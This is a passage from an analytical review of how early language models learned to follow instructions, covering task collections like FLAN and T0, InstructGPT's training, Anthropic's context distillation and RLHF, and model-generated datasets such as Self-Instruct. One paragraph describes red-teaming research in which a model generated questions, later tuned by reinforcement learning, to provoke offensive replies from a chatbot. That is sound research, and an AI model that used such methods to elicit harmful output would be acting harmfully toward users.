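T0 scored only 32.3, barely above the untuned T5 at 30.2. Copying the answer from one of the worked examples would have scored 28.5. Wang and colleagues suspected that their long definitions were too unlike T0's training prompts. Kung and Peng later found that T0 gave one of the permitted labels only about 65% of the time on the classification tasks. When they forced it to choose a permitted label, its accuracy rose from 34% to 51%. So T0 could do more of these tasks than its score suggested, but a new style of instruction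 could make it answer in the wrong form.

In this collection too, the number of tasks mattered more than the number of examples per task. Performance rose steadily each time the number of training tasks multiplied, but levelled off once each task had 64 examples. A T5 model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks did about as well as one with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 tasks.

Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to written principles. When the prompt contained only a task definition, a model trained on definitions scored 45, while a model trained on pairs of worked examples scored 22. Learning to imitate examples therefore did not teach these models to act on a description.

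In October 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google merged most of the earlier collections into one, known as Flan 2022. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) say it contains 1,836 tasks, including new material for reasoning, dialogue and programming. The largest model trained on it was Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Flan-PaLM improved on the untuned PaLM by an average of 9.4%.

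Longpre and colleagues compared the collections by training a copy of the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Collection | Built by | Released | Instruction only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Google Research | September 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
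| P3 (used for T0) | BigScience | October 2021 | 46.1 | 34.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Allen Institute for AI and universities | April 2022 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Flan 2022 | Google Research | October 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

Models trained on the three older collections did worse when the prompt included worked examples. Flan 2022 avoided this by training on prompts both with and without examples. When Longpre and colleagues removed the training prompts with examples, the score with examples fell to 38.7, and the score for instructions alone fell slightly, to 47.3. Removing reversed tasks lowered the score for instructions alone by nearly 9 points.

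MMLU was not part of the training data, but testing on it is less strict than holding out a whole cluster of tasks, because Flan 2022 contains many other question-answering tasks. As the collections grew to cover nearly every standard task, it became harder to find a kind of task that was new to the model.

These collections are now part of much larger training mixtures. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 5 billion tokens of Flan data among the 100 billion used for mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports 17 billion Flan tokens in the previous generation's mid-training data, so the base versions of these models have already trained on Flan's instructions.

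### The tasks the collections left out

Several groups had thus found that training a model on some kinds of task, described in words, improves its performance on other kinds, but their tests covered a narrow range of behaviour. All 11 datasets in T0's main evaluation were multiple choice, and Sanh and colleagues took the option T0 gave the highest probability as its answer, so it did not have to write anything. FLAN and T0 both trained on answers of at most 256 tokens, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks call for short responses. None of the main results concerned open-ended writing or long conversations, or showed that a model could criticise an answer or choose between two answers using a newly written principle.

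A few tasks in Natural Instructions come closer. Two verification tasks resemble judging, and BART scored 7 on them with or without full instructions. Ten others required small changes to a text, which resembles revision. On the ones in the test, full instructions raised the score only from 33 to 35, while a one-sentence command with a list of things to avoid raised it to 58. This is weak evidence for revision requests that list forbidden content, because ROUGE-L is a poor measure of rewriting. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can score well by copying the original.

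Super-NaturalInstructions also included some material about harm. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a training corpus of openly licensed text, lists a subset of Super-NaturalInstructions based on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Sorting comments by toxicity is fairly similar to comparing answers for harmlessness, but the dataset's creators had fixed the standard in advance, whereas researchers using Constitutional AI can change it by rewriting a sentence in the constitution.

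Longpre and colleagues saw instruction tuning on task collections as a foundation, and expected human feedback and model-written data to add to it. They expected model-written data to help especially with creative tasks and open-ended dialogue. The researchers observed that training on human feedback had produced strong results on open-ended requests but made models worse at many traditional language tasks. They thought the two kinds of training taught somewhat different things, which makes it less likely that a company could have built a good assistant from the task collections alone.

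### Doubts about what the models learned

A higher score on a new task doesn't prove that a model used the instruction. Kung and Peng, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this by reducing the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions to just the permitted labels for classification tasks and removing them entirely for other tasks. A T5 model with 770 million parameters that was trained and tested this way did almost as well as one given the full definitions.

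They also calculated that a model guessing among the permitted labels would score 42.6% on the classification tasks. The untuned T5 scored about 13%, and tuning on one example per task raised this to 43%. Most of that improvement could have come from learning to answer in the right form, since the share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. With 200 examples per task the score reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

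The prompts in these experiments still contained two worked examples, however, and a model can often infer a task from examples alone. Kung and Peng also got a different result with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 varied instructions rather than a collection of standard tasks. When they removed the definitions from its prompts, its score on writing tasks fell from 44 to 35, so it was evidently using the definitions.

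Model size may explain part of the disagreement. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) at UCLA and Salesforce removed different parts of the same definitions and retrained the models each time. Without the sentences explaining what each label meant, the 770-million-parameter T5 lost less than 1 point, but the 3-billion-parameter version lost more than 6. Yin and colleagues could still delete about 60% of the words in the definitions without lowering performance, and a short form listing the task type and permitted labels worked about as well as the full text.

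More worryingly, a model might do a familiar task regardless of the instruction. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, gave models NLI items with more than 30 different templates. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, and some contained an irrelevant sentence. T0++, a version of T0 trained on extra datasets, got 78% of the items right when properly instructed to judge whether the first text justified the second. It also got 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?" If it had been judging grammar, it would have answered yes every time, because all the sentences were grammatical, and scored 52.7%. It scored 72% when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark about the loss of inflections in Middle English.

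Webson and Pavlick rejected the possibility that the models were ignoring the prompts, because performance usually fell considerably when the models were given only the premise and hypothesis, with no added text. T0++ was the only model whose accuracy without examples differed significantly between all the template types, so training on more tasks may have made it more sensitive to the meaning of prompts. But it still performed NLI much too well when given instructions for a different task.

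Their argument assumed that people would do badly with such prompts. Webson, Loo, Pavlick and another colleague at Brown University tested this assumption on crowdworkers, about 500 of whom gave usable answers. When the instruction was an irrelevant sentence, people mostly treated the item as NLI anyway. On the Middle English prompt they scored 79%, close to the 83% scored by T0++ and Flan-T5. Doing the obvious task when an instruction makes no sense is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to understand instructions.

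The results were different for misleading prompts, which the researchers paired with items where the requested task and NLI had opposite answers. One prompt asked whether the rabbit passage and the sentence after it had many words in common. The correct answer is "yes", but the NLI answer is "no". People generally did what the prompt asked, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to give the NLI answer, even though T0++ had never been trained on NLI.

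This failure would matter for AI feedback, because rewriting a principle would change little if the feedback model had the same habit. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though its results varied a lot between prompts. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better fine-tuning data and RLHF may all have contributed, but they could not separate these causes because OpenAI had published little about how it built the model.

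## Instruction following learned from human demonstrations and preferences

Company alignment teams taught their models to follow instructions by paying people to write good answers or to choose between answers, so they did not need existing datasets. OpenAI did both for InstructGPT, while Anthropic relied mainly on choices, including for the helpful-only model in Constitutional AI. The dates and training methods of this work are the best evidence on premise 3, that the models in question got their ability to follow instructions from academic instruction tuning.

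### The first instructions

OpenAI began with too few instructions to train on. Customers using GPT-3 through the company's API, a service that lets other software send requests to a model, rarely gave it instructions, presumably because it didn't reliably follow them. Instead, they wrote text for it to continue. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a customer who wants names for a baby boy starts a numbered list with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third line empty.

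OpenAI therefore asked its contractors, whom it calls labelers, to write prompts. For some prompts, the labeler could choose any task. Others were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API. For a third kind, the labeler wrote an instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, together with several tweets and the right answer for each.

That third kind resembles a small, hand-made task collection. From an instruction with five solved cases, the researchers could make five training examples, each with one case as the question and the other four in the prompt. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the final fine-tuning data, but because instructions were reused in this way, there were fewer different instructions than prompts.

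OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labelers' early work to produce the first InstructGPT model, which it deployed in January 2021. Customers could try the model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, and now had a reason to type instructions. OpenAI needed prompts invented by labelers only to start this process, because it then trained later versions on customers' prompts, with personal information removed.

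The first InstructGPT model existed by January 2021, three months before Natural Instructions, eight before FLAN and nine before T0, so it cannot have been based on any of them. Natural Instructions probably drew on InstructGPT instead, since Mishra and colleagues tested it on GPT-3 through OpenAI's "davinci-instruct" engine. In November 2021, SiliconANGLE (2021) described the "Instruct series" as one of the most significant additions to the API. OpenAI made updated versions the default in January 2022 and published the InstructGPT paper in March. It later scheduled one of the early models, davinci-instruct-beta, for retirement in January 2024.

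The dates don't rule out academic influence on the 2022 version, because Ouyang and colleagues knew of FLAN and T0 by then and discuss both. For that version, the training recipe is better evidence than the dates.

### Three steps of training

In the first step, labelers wrote an answer to each of the 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. Many were short, and those for prompts that labelers had written averaged 38 tokens. The model trained on the full set 16 times. After the first pass it was already getting worse at predicting answers it hadn't trained on, but people still preferred the versions that had trained for longer.

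The second step produced the preference model. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The preference model was trained on these pairs with the same loss that Anthropic used for hard labels.

The third step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, all from customers. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the model tried to maximise

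$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the preference model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π with the subscript SFT is the probability that the model from the first step does. With β at 0.02, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.05 points. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that happen to score well. The researchers also mixed some pretraining text into the training, because reinforcement learning had worsened performance on several academic datasets.

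Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also followed some instructions that its training had barely covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, but the model could write a story in French on request, and it answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3 did. This is encouraging for premise 1, since AI feedback needs a model that can act on principles its training didn't cover. However, the evidence is anecdotal, because the researchers picked prompts that illustrated the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that the model got worse when an instruction contained several constraints at once, as many of Anthropic's principles do.

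Academic datasets played a minor part in the training. The preference model started from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including one for natural language inference and several for question answering. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as mostly a historical accident and report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3. These datasets were also not the instruction collections credited in the account.

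### GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 data

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also tested directly whether the academic collections would have been enough. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on the data for T0++, the larger version of T0. FLAN had 1.2 million examples and T0++ had 96 million, so they cut the T0++ data to a million to make the two comparable. They saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that scored highest on their own preference model. In both cases, that version had trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's scores had stopped rising after about 400,000, so more training probably wouldn't have improved it.

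Labelers compared each model with a supervised baseline, GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the labelers' answers. They preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4% of the time, the FLAN version 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT won 78% of the time against FLAN and 79% against T0.

The FLAN and T0 versions lost more than 70% of the comparisons, so the paper's introduction understates the gap when it describes them as "slightly worse" than the baseline. The baseline had also learned from only about 13,000 examples, while the other two had used nearly 900,000 academic ones. When responses to these requests were rated for quality on a seven-point scale, the FLAN and T0 versions did better than GPT-3 with no added prompt and about as well as GPT-3 with a good one. The good prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers spent an hour each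 looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also think it is hard for academic datasets to cover the variety of inputs that real users provide. They suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both kinds of data.

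An obvious objection is that the test conditions favored InstructGPT. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, as did most of InstructGPT's later training prompts. The judges were labelers following OpenAI's guidelines, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to produce what such labelers liked. For most of the project, OpenAI also admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the customer group towards those employees' networks.

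The researchers made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But these last two checks compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, and the reported comparison with FLAN and T0 used only InstructGPT-style prompts. The second group of labelers came from the same two contracting firms as the first.

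I think the objection limits what the test can show about instruction following in general.

 

On academic tasks the order can reverse, as it did when Tk-Instruct outscored InstructGPT on Super-NaturalInstructions, so each kind of training seems to work best on requests like its own. In the first stage of Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites an answer, such as one about a neighbour's wifi. This is closer to the open-ended requests of OpenAI's customers, 6.6% of which asked for some kind of rewriting. In the second stage, a model picks option A or B, which is closer to an academic dataset. The test therefore gives some reason to doubt that FLAN or T0 data would have been good preparation for the first stage, but little evidence about the second. None of the models in the test had to write critiques, revise harmful answers or compare answers.

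### Anthropic's prompt and context distillation

Anthropic's first published assistant was a base model with a long prompt. The prompt, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), consisted of 14 invented conversations, totalling 4,600 words, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two researchers wrote them without much planning. When a new request followed this text, a 52-billion-parameter base model tended to respond as the assistant would. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, apparently because that suited the assistant's character.

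Most of the prompt was unnecessary for this purpose. When the researchers cut it to a single conversation, contractors still preferred the short version's answers 47% of the time. The researchers did not test the model without a prompt, because it would have been very unlikely to keep to a conversational format. This supports premise 2 if "pretraining alone" means a model with no examples in its prompt. If examples are allowed, the 47% result counts against the premise, because one example was nearly enough.

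However, the model has to process a long prompt with each request, and this one filled most of the 8,192 tokens that the model could take in. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would remove the need for a prompt, but its effect differs from that of prompting. In the researchers' example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that texts tend to count upwards, but it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

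They devised context distillation to get the effect of the prompt without the prompt. It trains a model to make the predictions that the original model makes when the prompt is present. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where *C* is the prompt, *X* is some other text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p* with the subscript θ is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

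$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the prompted model gives "Sure" a 60% chance of being the next token and all other tokens together 40%, while the model in training gives "Sure" 10% and the others 90%. The divergence is then 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. If training raises the second model's probability for "Sure" to 50%, the divergence falls to about 0.02, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match.

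The researchers put the prompt in front of passages of text, half of them ordinary pretraining data and half questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. At each position, they recorded the probabilities of the 50 tokens that the prompted 52-billion-parameter model rated most likely, and grouped all the others into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities without the prompt. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one, choosing it about 53% of the time.

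The distilled model thus learned to act as an assistant from 14 conversations and another model's predictions, without a collection of tasks or a large set of human answers.

### Learning from comparisons alone

Anthropic used the distilled model to begin collecting human preferences. In the company's April 2022 RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues describe a chat page where crowdworkers could ask for help with any text-based task. At each turn, the page displayed two answers, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful.

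They gathered the helpfulness comparisons in three batches. The first 44,000 compared answers from the distilled model. For the next 52,000, the distilled model usually wrote 16 answers to a message and an early preference model selected the best. The last 22,000 compared answers from models trained with RLHF, which the researchers replaced with newer ones roughly every week. As the models improved, workers were choosing between better answers, so the preference model could learn finer distinctions.

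Before training on these choices, the preference model learned from millions of public comparisons. Some comparisons paired a popular Stack Exchange answer with a less popular one, some did the same with Reddit comments, and others paired versions of a Wikipedia passage from before and after an editor removed vandalism. This data came from outside the company, but it consisted of ordinary people's votes and edits rather than academic tasks with instructions.

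Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from the human comparison data for reinforcement learning, along with 369,000 generated by a language model prompted with about ten good human examples. Models were already generating most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning prompts eight months before Constitutional AI, although people still supplied the judgments.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not train its model to imitate answers written by labelers. Bai and colleagues considered only three steps essential: collecting human feedback, training a preference model and running RLHF. They thought context distillation was much closer to prompting than to OpenAI's supervised stage.

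The researchers' evidence that this training taught instruction following is partly indirect, because they mainly measured whether people liked the answers. But RLHF on ordinary conversations also made models trained on code better at programming, which the researchers attribute to better instruction following in general. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved at academic tasks when the prompt contained no examples, while smaller models got worse. Google had found a similar split by model size with FLAN, so both kinds of training may depend on what a large base model can already do.

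### The helpful-only model

By December 2022, Anthropic had dropped context distillation as well. The table compares the published recipes.

| Model | Published | Between pretraining and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's distilled assistant | December 2021 | Context distillation | None |
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | About 13,000 answers by labelers | Human comparisons |
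| Anthropic's RLHF assistants | April 2022 | Context distillation | Human comparisons |
| Helpful-only model for Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Nothing | Human comparisons of helpfulness |

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained their new RLHF models directly from base models, because context distillation had brought little benefit compared with reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the critiques and revisions therefore learned to follow instructions through reinforcement learning on people's choices between answers, without context distillation or tuning on task collections.

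This could only have worked if the base model already gave helpful answers some of the time. The experiment with a one-conversation prompt suggests that a model of this size could do so with very little guidance.

Context distillation may still have influenced the helpful-only model indirectly. Bai and colleagues took their approach to helpfulness labels from the April paper, in which many of the comparisons were between answers from distilled models. The preference model probably learned partly from those comparisons. The 14 conversations would then have had a distant influence on the helpful-only model, but Anthropic's own researchers wrote them.

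The base models' training data is a bigger uncertainty. Anthropic's 2021 models were trained on about 55% filtered web pages, 32% books and 10% Python code, with small amounts of text such as Wikipedia and film scripts. None of the listed sources is a task collection. But Bai and colleagues say they had improved their base models by the time of Constitutional AI, and the 2021 list doesn't cover the newer training data. That data could have included some academic instruction data, either added deliberately or picked up with the web pages.

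Unless that happened on a significant scale, premise 3 is false for the helpful-only model. It doesn't apply to the usual feedback model either, because that was a base model with no instruction training. Academic work might still have given Anthropic's researchers an idea, but they also had more direct experience with training models to follow instructions. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and she is an author of all three Anthropic papers that led to the helpful-only model.

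## Models that write their own training data

Premise 4 is that AI feedback needs models whose output is good enough to train on, and premise 5 is that academic work established that model output meets this standard. The quality required depends on which part of a training example the model writes.

A model can write an input, such as a question or a request, or an answer, such as an explanation or a translation. It can also attach a label from a fixed list, for example by marking a film review as positive or negative. Finally, it can judge an existing answer by criticising it or choosing it over another. In Constitutional AI, models wrote most of the prompts (inputs), all of the revisions (answers) and all of the harmlessness comparisons (judgments).

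### Earlier uses of generated data

By 2015, researchers in machine translation were training systems on inputs that a model had written. A system that translates English into German learns from pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce, while text in German alone is plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) ran 3.6 million German sentences through a German-to-English system and added the resulting pairs to their training data. This method, called back-translation, uses the machine-made English only as input, so the new system still learns to produce German that people wrote.

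The new system scored 26.5 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, up from 23.6. When Sennrich and colleagues paired German sentences with an empty placeholder instead of back-translated English, the score reached only 24.6, so imperfect English was much more useful than none. The quality of the English made little difference. With back-translations from systems that scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3, the final English-to-German systems scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6, respectively.

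In self-training, people write the inputs and the model writes the answers. He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, trace the idea to 1965 and explain why it looks as if it shouldn't work. Training on the old model's answers minimises

$$L = -\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is an input and *y* a possible answer. This is lowest when the new model's probabilities equal the old one's. If a model gives a correct translation 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, its own output contains the same mixture, and training on it should change nothing.

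In one experiment, researchers trained a translation system on 100,000 pairs of sentences, had it translate millions more English sentences, trained it on those translations, and then trained it again on the real pairs. Its BLEU score rose from 15.6 to 17.5. Most of the gain came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model has to give the same answer from slightly different internal states, which makes its answers to similar inputs more alike. If most of those answers are right, a wrong one can move closer to them.

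He et al. checked this with a small network that had learned to add two numbers below 100 from only 250 sums. Self-training reduced its average error from 7.6 to 6.2, and shuffling the two numbers during self-training reduced it to 4.5. The same smoothing made some answers worse, because a mistake on one sum can also spread to nearby sums.

Back-translation and self-training both need a model that has already learned the task from human examples. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, needed only a base model and a prompt. To create pairs of sentences labeled by how similar their meanings were, they chose the label first and had GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, write a sentence to fit it. One prompt began "Task: Write two sentences that mean the same thing", gave the first sentence in quotation marks, and ended with the opening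 quotation mark of the second. GPT2-XL's sentence ended at the next quotation mark it produced. For "A man is playing a flute", it wrote "He's playing a flute."

When the prompt asked for sentences that were only somewhat similar, GPT2-XL might write one with the same meaning. The researchers therefore compared each token's probability under the intended description, *p*, with its highest probability under any description that called for greater similarity, *q*. If *p* was lower, they multiplied it by

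$$\alpha = e^{100\,(p - q)}$$

For example, if *p* were 0.10 and *q* were 0.12, α would be about 0.14, and the model would become much less likely to choose that token. Without this correction, the average score on five sets of similarity tests fell from 76.1 to 65.5.

The data was still poor. Schick and Schütze checked 100 pairs and found that only 47% of those meant to match in meaning did. GPT2-XL had rewritten "A man is playing the cello" as "The cello is playing the man." But a model trained on the data averaged 75.2 across seven sets of tests, against 74.2 for the same kind of model trained on hundreds of thousands of human-labelled pairs from natural language inference. The researchers improved the results by softening the labels, using 0.9 instead of 1 for the same meaning, and by adding randomly paired sentences labelled as unrelated, which nearly all of them were.

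In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used a base model to write questions for testing a chatbot (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). They gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, the line "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1, and cut off each continuation at its first question mark. They collected half a million questions this way and put them to a chatbot, which was Gopher with a different prompt. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

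Most of the questions written to provoke the chatbot could fail as long as some worked, but there was a risk that they would be too similar. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the questions more provocative, one version got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

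Models produced the questions, the replies and the judgments in this experiment. The classifier that judged the replies was a smaller version of Gopher that the researchers had fine-tuned on an existing dataset of conversations labelled for offensiveness. Unlike the feedback model in Constitutional AI, it did not apply a written principle.

### Self-Instruct

Each of these datasets served a single task. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a model invent the tasks as well. Yizhong Wang had already led the work on Super-NaturalInstructions, and the new project, from the University of Washington and four other institutions, aimed to get beyond the standard tasks of language research. It used the largest base version of GPT-3. The procedure has seven steps:

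1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. These seed tasks start the pool.
2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:". GPT-3 continues the list from Task 9.
3. GPT-3 decides whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible outputs. Its prompt contains 31 solved cases.
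4. GPT-3 writes inputs and outputs for the task, after seeing worked examples of other tasks. Usually it writes the input first, but for classification tasks it writes the output first.
5. Simple filters remove repetitive or malformed material.
6. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the procedure returns to step 2.
7. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on everything it has produced.

Step 4 reverses the order to correct a bias toward one label. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task such as detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote a grammatical sentence, so nearly every example would have had the same label. Writing the labels first and then an input for each one gives every label some examples. Schick and Schütze had used the same order when they fixed a similarity label and asked a model for a sentence to match.

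The main filter uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and scores its length relative to the lengths of the texts, here from 0 to 1. A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction in it. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea". "Write a poem about the moon" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83, so the filter rejects it. "Write a story about the moon" shares four and scores 0.67, so it passes. The filter removes near-copies but doesn't check whether a task makes sense. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that repeat the input, and identical inputs with different outputs.

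GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples this way, for about $600. Fine-tuning cost another $338. The outputs averaged only 19 words.

One of the researchers checked 200 instructions, with one example of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three parts were valid in only 54%. GPT-3 was evidently better at generating tasks than at completing them. It answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of computer code. It produced a meaningless list of numbers for each of several job candidates when asked to find the best-paid one, and answered "Highest salary".

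The check may have been lenient. The paper's examples of valid outputs include instructions to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

### What GPT-3 gained

Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, giving it only the definition of each task. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

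| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| T0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on both Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The 33-point gain over GPT-3 is so large partly because GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant and repetitive text until it reached the length limit, which kept its score low. In the earlier Super-NaturalInstructions paper, GPT-3 scored 45.0 when each prompt also contained two worked examples. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but this suggests that much of the gain came from learning to give an answer and then stop, which examples in the prompt can also achieve. As with Anthropic's prompted assistant, whether this supports premise 2 depends on whether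 few-shot prompting is allowed.

The comparison with T0's data is more informative about the quality of the data GPT-3 wrote. Both versions started from the same model and trained on a similar number of examples, since the researchers had cut T0's data to 50,000. The version trained on generated data did slightly better than the one trained on T0's data, which many people had spent months preparing.

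The comparison with InstructGPT used text-davinci-001, an early version that the researchers describe as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. They left newer versions out of this test because those had probably been trained on its tasks.

A second test did include the newer versions. It used 252 instructions for practical tasks such as writing emails and planning trips, and two of the researchers rated the responses without knowing which model had written them. When responses with minor flaws were counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5 percentage points of text-davinci-001 and clearly beat the versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better still.

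### Why flawed examples can still teach

The examples helped even though nearly half contained an error, partly because a wrong answer can still have the right form. When GPT-3 answers a question about capitals with the wrong city, the example still shows that a question calls for a short answer and that the text then ends. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the fine-tuned model stopped improving after a few hundred generated instructions, which are too few to teach it much about the world but may be enough to teach it how to respond. Kung and Peng's experiments also suggested this, since much of their models' improvement could have come from learning the format.

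Errors also do less damage when they are scattered. If 100 examples of the same question had 58 right answers and 42 wrong answers that were all different, a model that learned these proportions exactly would give the right answer a probability of 58% and each wrong one 1%. It would be right every time if it always chose its most probable answer. Wang and colleagues tested their models by taking the most probable token at each step.

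This protection disappears if the errors are consistent. GPT-3 generated all the data, so if it consistently got something wrong, the data would repeat the error and fine-tuning would probably strengthen it. Self-Instruct therefore seems better suited to bringing out a model's existing abilities than to correcting its errors.

The researchers then had text-davinci-003 write a better output for every instruction and input, and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. The resulting model did 10% better on the practical instructions. Adding more of the original data could not have achieved this, because the benefit of extra data on those tasks had almost levelled off after 16,000 training instructions.

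### Unnatural Instructions

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) needed even fewer examples from people. The researchers, at Tel Aviv University and Meta AI, included Timo Schick, who had also created the sentence-similarity data. They took 15 examples from the training part of Super-NaturalInstructions and divided them into five sets of three. Each prompt listed three examples and then the heading "Example 4", and the model wrote the fourth.

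The model first wrote an instruction, an input and any constraints on the output, such as "The output should be 'Yes' or 'No'". The researchers sampled tokens at random in this step for variety. The model then wrote the output in a separate step, where they always took the most probable token for accuracy. In a smaller test, a model trained on data made this way scored 46.9. The score fell to 45.2 when everything was written in one random pass, and to 41.7 when the constraints were removed entirely.

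Filters removed duplicates, copies of the prompt and examples with missing parts, which left a core of 68,478 examples. The model then reworded the instructions, usually in two ways each. For example, it turned a formal instruction about classifying recipes into a question about whether the dish was savory or sweet. Combining the new wordings with the existing inputs and outputs brought the total to 240,670 examples.

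The researchers checked 200 core examples and judged 56.5% of them correct, close to the 54% for Self-Instruct. Another 4.5% had incomprehensible instructions, 17.5% had unsuitable inputs and 21.5% had wrong outputs. They argue that many incorrect examples are still informative. In one, the instruction referred to a list of countries and capitals, but the input was only a clue about a capital on two continents, and the output was "Istanbul, Turkey". Istanbul lies on two continents, but the capital of Turkey is Ankara, so the output is also wrong, which the researchers don't mention.

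The best evidence in "Unnatural Instructions" is a comparison between two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one fine-tuned on 64,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and the other on 64,000 generated examples. The paper also evaluated a third version, trained on the full generated dataset with rewordings. The tests included T0's held-out tasks, the difficult problems of BIG-bench Hard in their original format, and LMentry, a set of elementary language tasks.

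| Training data | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0's held-out tasks | BIG-bench Hard | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| Generated core | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| Generated core with rewordings | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

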